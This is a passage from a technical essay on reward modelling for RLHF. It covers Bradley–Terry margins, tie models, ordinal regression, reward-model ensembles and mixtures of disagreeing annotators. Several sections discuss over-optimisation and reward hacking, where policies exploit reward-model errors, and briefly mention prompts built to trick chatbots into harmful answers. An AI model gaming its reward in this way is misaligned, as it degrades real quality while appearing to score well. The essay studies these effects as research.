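All of these margins repair the Bradley–Terry model rather than reject it, because each response still has a single reward. Developers can use the finished reward model as before, to rank responses or train a policy. They can also delete $m$ from the loss without changing the data, the network or any later step, as Meta did between Llama 2 and Llama 3.

This classification holds because the margin appears only in the training loss. To compare two new responses, the developer subtracts one reward from the other and adds nothing. It would be different if someone proposed

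$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y') - m(x,y,y')\big)$$

as a model of how people choose, with a separate $m$ for every pair. The probability would no longer depend on the reward difference alone, so the difference claim would be gone. The margin could even do all the work of the free pair score $s(x,y,y')$, which fits almost any set of frequencies.

A constant margin raises a doubt about the logistic claim, because it makes a 70% preference correspond to a reward difference of 3.29, and the relation between frequencies and fitted rewards is no longer logistic. The relation is still increasing, so the margin does not challenge the scalar and difference claims. Calling the constant margin a rejection of Bradley–Terry would require placing the logistic claim in the model's core and treating $m$ as a hypothesis about human choice, whereas its users treat it as a training setting.

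Varying margins can produce different reward differences, such as 0.847 and 3.29, for two pairs with the same 70% preference. If preference probability depends only on the reward difference, as Bradley–Terry assumes, at least one of those values is wrong. But that is an error in estimating the rewards, and it does not commit the developer to another theory of choice.

### The charge that margins are ad hoc

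Afsharrad and colleagues object that margins and scaled losses are ad hoc, mainly because they are not based on a mathematical model of how annotators choose a rating. As a result, developers have to set the values by hand, with no principled way to decide whether "significantly better" should get a value of 1 or 3, and must reset them whenever the rating scale changes.

Llama 2's numbers bear out the main complaint. A loss of the form $-\log p$ normally comes from a model in which $p$ is the probability of the observed answer. Take two responses with equal rewards, so that $d = 0$. An annotator has eight possible answers, four ratings in each direction. With the large margins, $\sigma(d-m)$ gives the four ratings 0.047, 0.119, 0.269 and 0.5, and the total for both directions is 1.87. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so these can't be the probabilities of the annotator's answers. (If every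 vote has the same positive margin, the total for the two possible choices is below 1, and one can assign the remainder to ties.)

Afsharrad and colleagues instead propose ordinal regression, which learns the boundaries between ratings from the data. Its best version beat the margin term in nine of twelve comparisons, tied in one and lost in two. Lacking a model of the annotator seems to make the margin term perform worse in practice, though not in every case.

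Lakatos distinguished three senses of "ad hoc", none of which concerns whether a loss comes from a probability model. A change to a theory is ad hoc if it predicts nothing new, if none of its new predictions has been confirmed, or if it is unconnected to the research programme's positive heuristic, which is the plan for developing the programme's auxiliary hypotheses. The third sense is closest to the complaint about margins.

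Llama 2's margins were ad hoc in that they weren't derived from a model of the annotator, but they relied on the testable idea that a stronger rating indicates a larger reward difference. If so, annotators should agree more often about pairs with strong ratings, and even a reward model trained without margins should predict those pairs better. *Llama 2* reports both patterns, with reward model accuracy of 79.1% for the strongest rating and 54.5% for the weakest. People should also repeat strong preferences more reliably. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose the same side again in 73.9% of cases where they had first said "much better" and in 58.6% where they had said "slightly better", but there were only 75 repeated comparisons, so chance could explain the gap. These predictions are not very surprising, but they don't follow from the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which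 implies nothing about ratings.

Conversely, someone could derive margins from a complete annotator model that fits the existing ratings but predicts nothing beyond them. That would answer the objection from Afsharrad and colleagues, but Lakatos would still call it ad hoc.

A change to the loss can be ad hoc, or lack a model of the annotator, without rejecting the Bradley–Terry model. A loss with no model of the annotator can still keep every core claim. Lakatos applied the term "ad hoc" to auxiliary hypotheses, so a change that is ad hoc in his sense belongs to the protective belt around the core.

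## Tie models and graded preferences

A constant margin leaves some probability unassigned, which can be read as the probability of a tie if the annotator can declare one. Statisticians had developed models of ties by 1970, and adding more thresholds extends them to graded ratings such as "slightly better". Unlike a constant margin, these models assign a probability to every answer the annotator could have chosen.

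### Two models of a tie

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published their model in 1967. They had in mind judges whose perception is not sharp enough to detect a small difference, according to Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. Suppose the judge's impression of the difference between two responses is the true reward difference $d$ plus logistic noise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge picks $y$ whenever the impression is above zero. Rao and Kupper instead require it to exceed a threshold $\alpha$, and the judge declares a tie if it lies between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. Let $\nu = e^{\alpha}$, and write $\gamma = e^{r(x,y)}$ and $\gamma' = e^{r(x,y')}$ for the strengths of the two responses. Then

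$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + \nu\gamma'} = \sigma(d - \log\nu), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2-1)\,\gamma\gamma'}{(\gamma+\nu\gamma')(\gamma'+\nu\gamma)}.$$

Roger Davidson (1970) started from Luce's choice axiom, which he took to require that the odds of a win for $y$ against a win for $y'$ equal $\gamma$ to $\gamma'$, whether or not ties are possible. He added a rule for ties, that their probability be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. If the wins are proportional to $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$, ties must then be proportional to $\sqrt{\gamma\gamma'}$, and making the three probabilities add up to 1 gives

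$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma+\gamma'+2\nu\sqrt{\gamma\gamma'}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{\gamma\gamma'}}{\gamma+\gamma'+2\nu\sqrt{\gamma\gamma'}}.$$

In both models $\nu$ controls how common ties are, but on different scales. Ties disappear, and the Bradley–Terry model returns, at $\nu = 1$ in Rao and Kupper's model and at $\nu = 0$ in Davidson's. Chen and colleagues use $\nu = 3$ and $\nu = 1$ respectively, so that equally good responses tie half the time. With those values, a reward difference of 1 gives:

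| Model | $y$ wins | Tie | $y'$ wins | Odds for $y$ among decided comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.731 | none | 0.269 | 2.72 |
| Rao–Kupper, $\nu=3$ | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.109 | 4.35 |
| Davidson, $\nu=1$ | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.143 | 2.72 |

Discarding the ties in Davidson's model leaves exactly the Bradley–Terry odds. In Rao and Kupper's model, the remaining odds favour the better response more strongly, because the judge votes only on strong impressions, which favour that response more often. These decided votes also violate the product rule. If $a$ is 1 above $b$ and $b$ is 1 above $c$, the product rule gives odds of 18.9 for $a$ over $c$, while the model gives 16.5. The corresponding win rates are 95.0% and 94.3%, and detecting this difference reliably would take nearly 8,000 decided votes between $a$ and $c$.

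How often pairs tie is a better test. Unlike the original Bradley–Terry model, the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models predict a pair's tie rate from the split of its decided votes. If those votes favour one response by 53 to 1, the Rao–Kupper model with $\nu = 3$ predicts ties in 11% of comparisons, and Davidson's with $\nu = 1$ predicts 21%.

### A constant margin as a tie model with no ties

The Rao–Kupper probability of a win is $\sigma(d - \log\nu)$, so a recorded win contributes $-\log\sigma(d-\log\nu)$ to the loss. This is the loss with a constant margin $m = \log\nu$. Training with a constant margin therefore uses the win term of a tie model with $\nu = e^m$, on data with no recorded ties. Chen and colleagues similarly note that Offset DPO matches their Rao–Kupper version of DPO if the offset is fixed and the data contain only wins.

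A given margin implies how often a judge would call two equally good responses a tie. The probability is $(\nu-1)/(\nu+1)$, which is 46% for a margin of 1 and 91% for a margin of 3. Few developers who set a margin of 3 would claim that their annotators tie equally good responses that often.

The missing ties also explain why margins inflate rewards. In the earlier example, where 70% of votes favour $a$ and every vote gets a margin of 3, the fitted reward difference is 3.29. A full Rao–Kupper loss would include the ties, and each tie would pull the two rewards together. If the ties are lost but the developer knows that the judge could declare them, the correct quantity to fit is the probability that $a$ wins given that the vote is not a tie. With $\nu = e^3$, a 70% share of the decided votes then corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.45, about half the Bradley–Terry estimate of 0.85.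 The margin loss instead raises the estimate above 0.85, although it uses a term from the Rao–Kupper model.

### From one threshold to several

Ratings fit the same scheme with more thresholds. Suppose the annotator answers "slightly better" if the impression falls between 1 and 2, "better" if it falls between 2 and 3, and "significantly better" if it is above 3. These thresholds are Llama 2's larger set of margins. The probability that the annotator finds $y$ at least "better" is $\sigma(d-2)$, and the margin loss uses this probability for pairs rated "better". So a margin that varies with the rating gives the probability of a preference at least as strong as the recorded one, using hand-chosen thresholds.

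Since $\sigma(d-2)$ is the probability of answering "better" or "significantly better", the probability of answering exactly "better" is $\sigma(d-2)-\sigma(d-3)$. For two equally good responses, the four ratings in one direction have probabilities of 0.231, 0.150, 0.072 and 0.047, from "negligibly better" to "significantly better". These add up to one half, so the two directions together add up to 1. The margin loss's total was 1.87 because its figure for each weaker rating includes all the stronger ones.

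In training, the margin loss and the full likelihood can push rewards in opposite directions. If a pair is rated "slightly better" and the reward model currently gives it a difference of 5, the margin loss still pushes the two rewards apart, though only weakly, with a slope of 0.02. The full likelihood pulls them together with a slope of 0.93 and is highest at a difference of 1.5, in the middle of the interval. A mild rating is evidence that the difference is both positive and small, but the margin loss uses only the evidence that it is positive.

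Another heuristic, soft labels, does set an upper limit on the reward difference. It treats "better" as though, say, 85% of people had chosen that response, so the loss is lowest at a reward difference of 1.73. But the developer again has to guess the percentages.

Afsharrad and colleagues learn the thresholds along with the rewards. Let $\zeta_1 < \dots < \zeta_K$ be the thresholds for $K$ strengths of preference. In the symmetric version of their model, the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ with strength $k$ is

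$$\sigma(d-\zeta_k) - \sigma(d-\zeta_{k+1}),$$

where the second term is zero for the strongest rating. The annotator answers "about equal" when the impression lies between $-\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_1$. With only one strength of preference, this is the Rao–Kupper model with $\log\nu = \zeta_1$.

When the thresholds are learned, they and the rewards can grow without limit if the model places every training pair in the right interval, because multiplying them all by the same number above 1 then always lowers the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add a penalty on large thresholds. They also tried learning separate thresholds for the two directions, but the symmetric version had the higher average score in ten of twelve comparisons.

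Afsharrad and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two datasets in which people rated pairs on a seven-point scale. The symmetric version of ordinal regression had the highest average benchmark score in seven of twelve settings, compared with two other versions and the margin, scaled and soft-label losses. Its advantage is larger at predicting the ratings. On 448 held-out pairs, it gave the exact rating 29.7% of the time and came within one step 72.5% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also trained reward models with the three older losses and fitted thresholds to them afterwards. The best of these gave the exact rating 16.1% of the time and came within one step 48.7% of the time. Random guessing among the seven ratings would be exactly right 14% of the time.

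Compared with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, ordinal regression cut the number of errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282 and the average size of an error, measured in reward, by 87%. The drop in size is harder to interpret because the penalty on thresholds also holds down the scale of the rewards, which by itself makes errors smaller. The number of errors doesn't depend on scale, so its drop is better evidence.

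### What happens when annotators must choose

Most preference datasets offer no tie option, so an annotator who sees no difference has to pick something. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculate what this does to the rewards if the Rao–Kupper model is true and annotators break ties at random. Each response then collects its own wins and half of the ties. In the example with $\nu = 3$ and a true reward difference of 1, $y$ gets 0.475 plus half of 0.415, or 0.683. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes estimates the difference as 0.77. In general, the estimate falls short of a true difference $d$ by

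$$b(d) = \log\frac{1+\nu^2+2\nu e^{-d}}{2\nu+(1+\nu^2)e^{-d}}.$$

With $\nu = 3$, small differences shrink by about a quarter, and no difference shrinks by more than 0.51. The responses stay in the same order, but the spacing between them changes, and the penalised objective depends on that spacing. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that produces the two responses equally often, the trained policy gives $y$ 68% of the probability instead of 73%.

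To recover the true difference, the loss has to compare the votes with $\sigma(d-b(d))$ instead of $\sigma(d)$. The bias $b(d)$ acts as a margin that grows with the reward difference, and Liu and colleagues describe their correction as a variant of an adaptive margin. The bias is much smaller than the constant margin of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ for the same $\nu$, because here half of each tie counts as a vote for the other side.

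The size of the bias depends heavily on what we assume about guessing, and also on the tie model. In Rao and Kupper's model, the judge has an impression even when it is too weak to report. If a forced choice brings out that impression, the judge picks $y$ whenever it is above zero, and the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. In Davidson's model with $\nu = 1$, the probability of winning is $\sigma(d/2)^2$, and adding half the probability of a tie gives $\sigma(d/2)$. Random guessing would then halve every reward difference, which a developer could undo by halving $\beta$.

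Liu and colleagues tested the correction on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices without ties. The accuracy of a very small model trained with DPO rose on test pairs from 53.3% without the correction to 60.4% with $\nu = 5$, the best value they tried. A larger model with the same correction beat plain DPO in 56% of decided comparisons according to one language-model judge and 54% according to another.

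These gains don't show that annotators behave as the model assumes. At $\nu = 5$, the model predicts ties in two thirds of comparisons between equally good responses, and in 19% of comparisons where the rewards differ by 3. When Liu and colleagues used two language models to identify ties among the dataset's more than 160,000 pairs, one labeled 847 pairs as ties and the other 3,553, about 0.5% and 2%. The language models may have labeled too few ties, but $\nu = 5$ still looks more like a helpful training setting than a measurement of annotators' threshold for calling a tie.

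### DPO with ties

Developers who use DPO usually discard close pairs, as Meta did for Llama 3. Chen and colleagues asked whether those pairs could be useful. DPO's substitution of log-ratios for rewards needs only a reward difference, so they put it into both tie models and called the results DPO-RK and DPO-D. The formulas above show how a tie enters the loss. In the Rao–Kupper model,

$$P(\text{tie}) = (\nu^2-1)\,P(y \succ y')\,P(y' \succ y),$$

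so a tie has the same effect on training as two opposite wins, each with a margin of $\log\nu$. In Davidson's model it has the effect of half a win for each side.

For translation from Chinese and French into English, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, they trained a model with ordinary DPO, then for each post treated the pair with the smallest reward difference as tied.

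Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better response as the winner, made the results worse on all three tasks. DPO-RK and DPO-D, trained with the same pairs, performed about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the reference policy. They stayed closer because a tie favours a reward difference of zero, which in DPO means leaving the odds between the two responses where the reference policy had them. Ties therefore act as an extra penalty on moving away from the reference policy, an effect Chen and colleagues also saw when they added ties to ordinary DPO.

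They also tested whether the trained models could distinguish ties from clear preferences among new translations. Ordinary DPO, trained on clear pairs and interpreted using the Rao–Kupper formulas, correctly classified 87% of clear pairs but only 33% of ties. DPO-RK correctly classified 75% of clear pairs and 72% of ties. On tied pairs, ordinary DPO had typically learned an extreme preference for one response or the other, and its reward differences varied about ten times as widely as DPO-RK's.

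Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, independently arrived at the Rao–Kupper version of DPO. They counted two responses as tied if GPT-4 had given them the same quality score. With two base models, their method predicted preferences more accurately than DPO. It also did better on data with no ties. On such data, its loss is DPO's with a constant margin of 0.5, so ties can't be the cause of that gain.

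Ties can also be used without a tie model. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* recommends keeping the loss unchanged and adding pairs of equally good responses, either labeling them at random or including each pair once in each direction. If the tied responses differ in features that merely correlate with quality, this training makes the model rely less on those features. This is consistent with the poor results Chen and colleagues got from ties in ordinary DPO, because they measured performance on the original tasks, while tie training is meant to improve behavior in situations unlike the training data.

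The main gap in this evidence is that no person labelled the ties. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no substantial preference dataset with human-labelled ties existed, partly because annotation guidelines usually forbid them. The conference version, by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), adds results showing improvements over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning, but again with constructed ties. In the accompanying slides, Chen defines a tie in mathematics as two correct solutions to a problem that the model solved in all eight attempts, and in translation as a pair that different metrics rank differently. The HelpSteer ratings that Afsharrad and colleagues used come closest to filling the gap, because people gave them on a scale with a midpoint. But those experiments compare ways of using the whole scale, so they don't isolate the effect of the ties.

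### What a tie model changes

Tie models and ordinal regression repair the Bradley–Terry model by changing its assumption of forced choice, which concerns how a hidden preference becomes a recorded answer. Each response still has a single reward, and the probability of each answer still depends only on the difference between two rewards. Fang and colleagues group the Bradley–Terry, Rao–Kupper, Davidson and ordinal models into one family on this basis.

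Thresholds also seem to depend on the judge. Liu and colleagues had two language models label ties among the same responses, and one found four times as many as the other. Afsharrad and colleagues shifted ratings by one step to imitate annotators who use the scale differently. Even with every rating shifted, average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 81% and 85%, compared with 84% for the original ratings. The learned thresholds acted as a protective belt, absorbing the change and leaving the ranking of responses largely intact.

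The two tie models still differ on Luce's axiom. Someone who derives the Bradley–Terry model from that axiom and treats it as core must call Davidson's model a repair and Rao and Kupper's a rejection. For someone who starts from Thurstone's varying impressions, the Rao–Kupper threshold is the natural step, and Davidson's geometric mean lacks a psychological basis. If the core is only the scalar and difference claims, both models are repairs.

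Ties could still be evidence against the difference claim. All of these models treat a tie as a sign that two rewards are close, but an annotator may also decline to choose because one answer is more accurate, the other is kinder, and accuracy and kindness are hard to weigh against each other. Llama 2's lowest rating combined the two cases, since it covered both "negligibly better" and "unsure". If people tie more often on pairs with this kind of trade-off than on near-identical answers whose non-tied votes split in the same proportion, the probability of a tie depends on something besides the reward difference, and no choice of thresholds will make these models fit.

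## Several reward models: uncertainty or disagreement

Tie models still give each response a single reward. Some developers instead train several reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_k$, which score the same responses differently. These functions may be guesses at one true reward that the data can't yet determine, or they may be the rewards of groups of people who want different things. Both cases could produce the same scores. The Bradley–Terry model needs no change if the functions are guesses, but if they represent groups, the votes don't come from a single reward.

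### Combining guesses at one reward

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task with an incidental difference, such as the random seed. Ensembles of reward models are mainly a defence against over-optimisation. As training pushes a policy towards higher rewards, it produces more responses that the reward model overrates, and eventually quality falls while the reward keeps rising. Separately trained models should overrate different responses, so if their scores for one response differ widely, some of them may be overrating it.

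Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning the scores into one reward, namely the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for variance:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad \min_i r_i, \qquad \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r_1,\dots,r_k).$$

Suppose four of five models give response $a$ a score of 3 and the fifth gives it −2, while all five give $b$ 1.5. Response $a$ wins under the mean because its average is 2. Its minimum is −2, and a variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ reduces its score to 0, so $b$ wins under both of those rules. Each rule gives every response a single number, and the rest of RLHF runs as before.

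Comparisons do not determine the zero point of a model's rewards. This is harmless for a single model, but it affects the minimum and the variance penalty across several. Suppose one model scores $a$ and $b$ at 2 and 0, and another scores them at 0 and 1. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores gives $a$ the higher minimum, and subtracting 10 gives $b$ the higher minimum, although neither shift changes that model's predictions. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, uses the same term and warns that developers often overlook this step.

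Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the models with the lowest scores, at a cost equal to $\beta$ times the KL divergence from equal weights. The worst the adversary can do is

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big).$$

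A very large $\beta$ gives the mean, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives the minimum. If the rewards are normally distributed, the formula becomes the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance, so $1/(2\beta)$ replaces the hand-picked $\lambda$. Hahami and colleagues take $\beta$ from the penalised objective, though they concede that the two coefficients need not be equal.

They recommend the variance version as the default for small ensembles, which seems risky when $\beta$ is small. In the example with one dissenting model, $\beta = 0.1$ makes $\lambda$ equal to 5, and the score of $a$ falls to −18, whereas the exact formula gives −1.84. No weighting of the five models could produce a score below −2. Hahami and colleagues also point out this problem.

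### The experiments on over-optimisation

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of a response, so Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained five much smaller reward models on the same answer pairs, labelled by the gold model, using different random seeds. In one version of the data they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree.

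The first experiments used best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a policy writes up to 12,500 answers and the reward model picks one. With reward models of 44 million parameters, the ensembles' final gold scores were higher than the average for single models, by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. Taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores or penalising their variance showed no over-optimisation, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. Increasing the ensemble from three models to four helped, but adding a fifth made little difference.

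This design assumes a single true reward, because the gold model is a scalar reward model. Flipping labels at random treats disagreement as labeling error. Coste and colleagues could therefore show that ensembles help find a true reward when one exists, but they could not test whether real annotators share one.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary test pairs their accuracies were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

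In an experiment on summarizing Reddit posts, a larger reward model compared summaries chosen by best-of-$n$ sampling with those of the original policy. It preferred the chosen summaries 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had picked them, 87.3% when an ensemble from one pretraining run had, and 90% when an ensemble from five different pretraining runs had. Using the mean of the ensemble's rewards performed at or near the top in most settings, and using the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives, so the case for extreme caution is weaker here than in the gold-model experiment.

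Even in the most varied ensembles, the models shared some errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half the answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. All the reward models gave higher scores to outputs with these features, so comparing their scores did not reveal the problem. If five models make the same mistake, the variance is zero and the minimum equals the mean. A small variance is therefore evidence of a well-estimated reward only if the models could have made different mistakes.

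Later work has mostly tried to reduce the compute that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three small output layers on one shared network, and finds that they limit over-optimisation about as well as three complete models. But the layers may share errors, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining tend to make the same ones. *RewardUQ* compares two kinds of ensemble with two other ways of estimating uncertainty and finds no consistent winner. For methods that leave the underlying language model frozen, whether that model has already been trained as a reward model matters more than the choice of method. *RewardUQ* measures accuracy and calibration, but doesn't test whether better uncertainty estimates prevent over-optimisation.

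*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a policy closer to its reference during training on fixed data can worsen reward hacking when training continues on new responses. In that study, the penalty on moving away from the reference makes the policy cautious, while a three-model ensemble supplies the reward and measures uncertainty. The result is a reason not to assume that a more conservative start is safer, but it isn't direct evidence against taking the minimum score across reward models.

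All of these ensembles repair the Bradley–Terry model. *RewardUQ* explicitly assumes that a true reward exists by defining uncertainty as an interval for the "true underlying reward". The developer changes how to estimate that reward and how much to trust the estimate, but keeps all three Bradley–Terry claims about how the reward produces choices.

### Three groups and a cycle

Now let three reward functions belong to three equally large groups of judges:

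| Group | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Every judge follows the Bradley–Terry model. Groups 1 and 3 put $a$ above $b$ by 2 points, so they choose it with probability 0.881. Group 2 puts $a$ 4 points below $b$ and chooses it with probability 0.018. Pooling the groups gives

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{0.881 + 0.018 + 0.881}{3} \approx 0.593.$$

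The same calculation gives 0.593 for $b$ over $c$ and for $c$ over $a$. The pooled preferences form a cycle, so the scalar claim fails for them.

Averaging the groups' rewards hides the cycle. The other two rules hide it too, because every response has a minimum reward of 0 and the same variance. Fitting one Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of votes on each pair also gives the three responses equal rewards, even though each group strongly prefers one of them.

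In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that if each pair of responses is equally common in the data, a single fitted reward ranks responses by their average probability of beating the others. This is essentially the Borda count, a voting rule that ignores how much an outcome matters to each voter. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. If the information is worth 10 to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 to everyone else, its average value is 1.2, but 80% of users prefer a response without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if people always choose what they value more, no method can reliably recover the ranking by average value from any number of anonymous comparisons.

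Another approach keeps the scalar reward but changes how it combines the votes. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual fit can fail to put a response first even when it beats every other by majority. The paper proposes replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. The reward then ranks responses by how many others they beat, so the majority winner comes first if there is one. The three-group example has no majority winner, and the three rewards are still equal.

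### Modelling the disagreement

A mixture of judges keeps the groups separate. If group $u$ makes up a share $\eta_u$ of the judges and has reward $r_u$, the pooled probability is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sum_u \eta_u\,\sigma\big(r_u(x,y) - r_u(x,y')\big).$$

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit such a mixture with expectation–maximisation, which alternates between estimating which group produced which votes and refitting each group's reward. They also derive a lower bound on how much a group loses when the policy follows one pooled reward. The bound is higher for smaller groups and for groups with more distinctive preferences. In a test with film reviews, most simulated users wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced very positive reviews with no regard for length.

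Their alternative looks for the policy that does best for the worst-off group:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_u\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_u(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big).$$

Max-min training resembles the minimum rule for ensembles, but it averages over responses first and then finds the worst-off group, while an ensemble takes the minimum for each response and then averages over responses. In the three-group example, the ensemble's minimum is 0 for every response, so it gives no reason to prefer any policy. Ignoring the KL penalty, max-min training prefers a policy that uses the three answers equally often, which gives every group an average reward of 2, to one that always answers $a$, which gives group 2 an average of 0. No policy can do better for the worst-off group, because the three groups' average rewards always add up to 6.

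With a KL penalty, the max-min policy is also the best policy for some weighted average of the groups' rewards. Training can therefore use a single scalar reward, even though no such reward describes the votes. Finding the right weights is difficult, and *MPO* (2025) describes this kind of training as compute-intensive and unstable.

Distributional preference learning represents disagreement without identifying groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to output a distribution of rewards for each response. In one version the distribution is normal, with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, and the probability of preference is

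$$P(y \succ y') = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(y')^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. As in the model of Arena votes whose spread varies from pair to pair, the scalar claim survives but the difference claim doesn't. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. Then $a$ beats $b$ 63% of the time and $b$ beats $c$ 92% of the time, but $a$ beats $c$ only 74% of the time, which violates strong stochastic transitivity.

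The other version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores, and can violate even the scalar claim. If $a$ is equally likely to score 2, 4 or 9, $b$ to score 1, 6 or 8, and $c$ to score 3, 5 or 7, then $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, each with probability 5/9. But this version can't reproduce the three-group cycle from the groups' own scores. In that example, each response gets a 0 from one group, a 2 from another and a 4 from the third, so all three responses have the same distribution. The method draws the two scores in a comparison independently, so it loses the fact that the group that gives 4 to $a$ gives 2 to $b$.

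Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on HH-RLHF, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They did not give the model labels showing which criterion each annotator had used. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Ranking answers by the lowest 1% of each listed-score distribution cut this to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. In the normal version, the text explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data, so the conflict was detectable without the labels.

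### The same predictions from one true reward

Classifying these methods by checking their predicted frequencies against the product rule would put some ensembles in the wrong class. Suppose a developer is certain that one Bradley–Terry reward lies behind all the votes, but considers the three rows of the earlier table equally plausible candidates. The developer should then predict the next vote by averaging the three candidates' probabilities, which gives 0.593 for $a$ over $b$, for $b$ over $c$ and for $c$ over $a$. These predictions form a cycle, although every candidate rules cycles out.

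The difference appears once votes arrive. If $a$ wins one comparison with $b$, the second candidate becomes very unlikely, since it gave that result a probability of only 0.018. The developer should then put the chance that $a$ wins the next comparison at 87%. But if the table describes three groups and each vote comes from a different randomly chosen person, the forecast stays at 59% after any number of votes. A second vote from the same person would still have an 87% chance of favouring $a$. The test therefore needs repeated votes and a record of who cast them.

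What a developer should do also depends on whether the variance in rewards reflects uncertainty or disagreement. Distributional preference learning and a Bayesian reward model with little data can both give a normal distribution of rewards for each response, and a developer can subtract a variance penalty from the mean in either case. More comparisons will shrink the penalty if the variance comes from limited data, but if it comes from disagreement, the penalty will permanently lower the scores of responses that divide people. In the college example, the grant information has a variance of 19.4, so a penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ lowers its average value from 1.2 to −8.5. Poorer students would then not get the advice they need, even though the same penalty helped against harmful answers.

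Some methods leave open whether the spread in rewards represents uncertainty or disagreement, and their formulas alone don't settle it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) learns a distribution over quality ratings and presents it as a measure of both the model's confidence and disagreement between annotators. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the two separately, using an ensemble for uncertainty and three simulated annotators for disagreement, but then uses both to discount a single reward.

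Using a mixture of judges means giving up the scalar claim for pooled votes, because one number per response may not be enough to order the responses. The mixture can still be called a repair, since each judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and only the common-judge assumption has changed. That position is consistent, but it requires a separate reward $r_j(x,y)$ for each judge $j$. In standard RLHF, developers fit and maximise a single reward $r(x,y)$, and no such function exists for the three groups' pooled votes.

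### What a mixture still forbids

A mixture can produce cycles, but only up to a point. The triangle inequality from the study of gambles, which any fixed mixture of Bradley–Terry judges satisfies, is equivalent to

$$P(a \succ b) + P(b \succ c) + P(c \succ a) \le 2,$$

since a ranking can agree with at most two of the three results. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) credits Block and Marschak with the underlying result, from 1960, that choosing by randomly varying values is equivalent to drawing a ranking at random.

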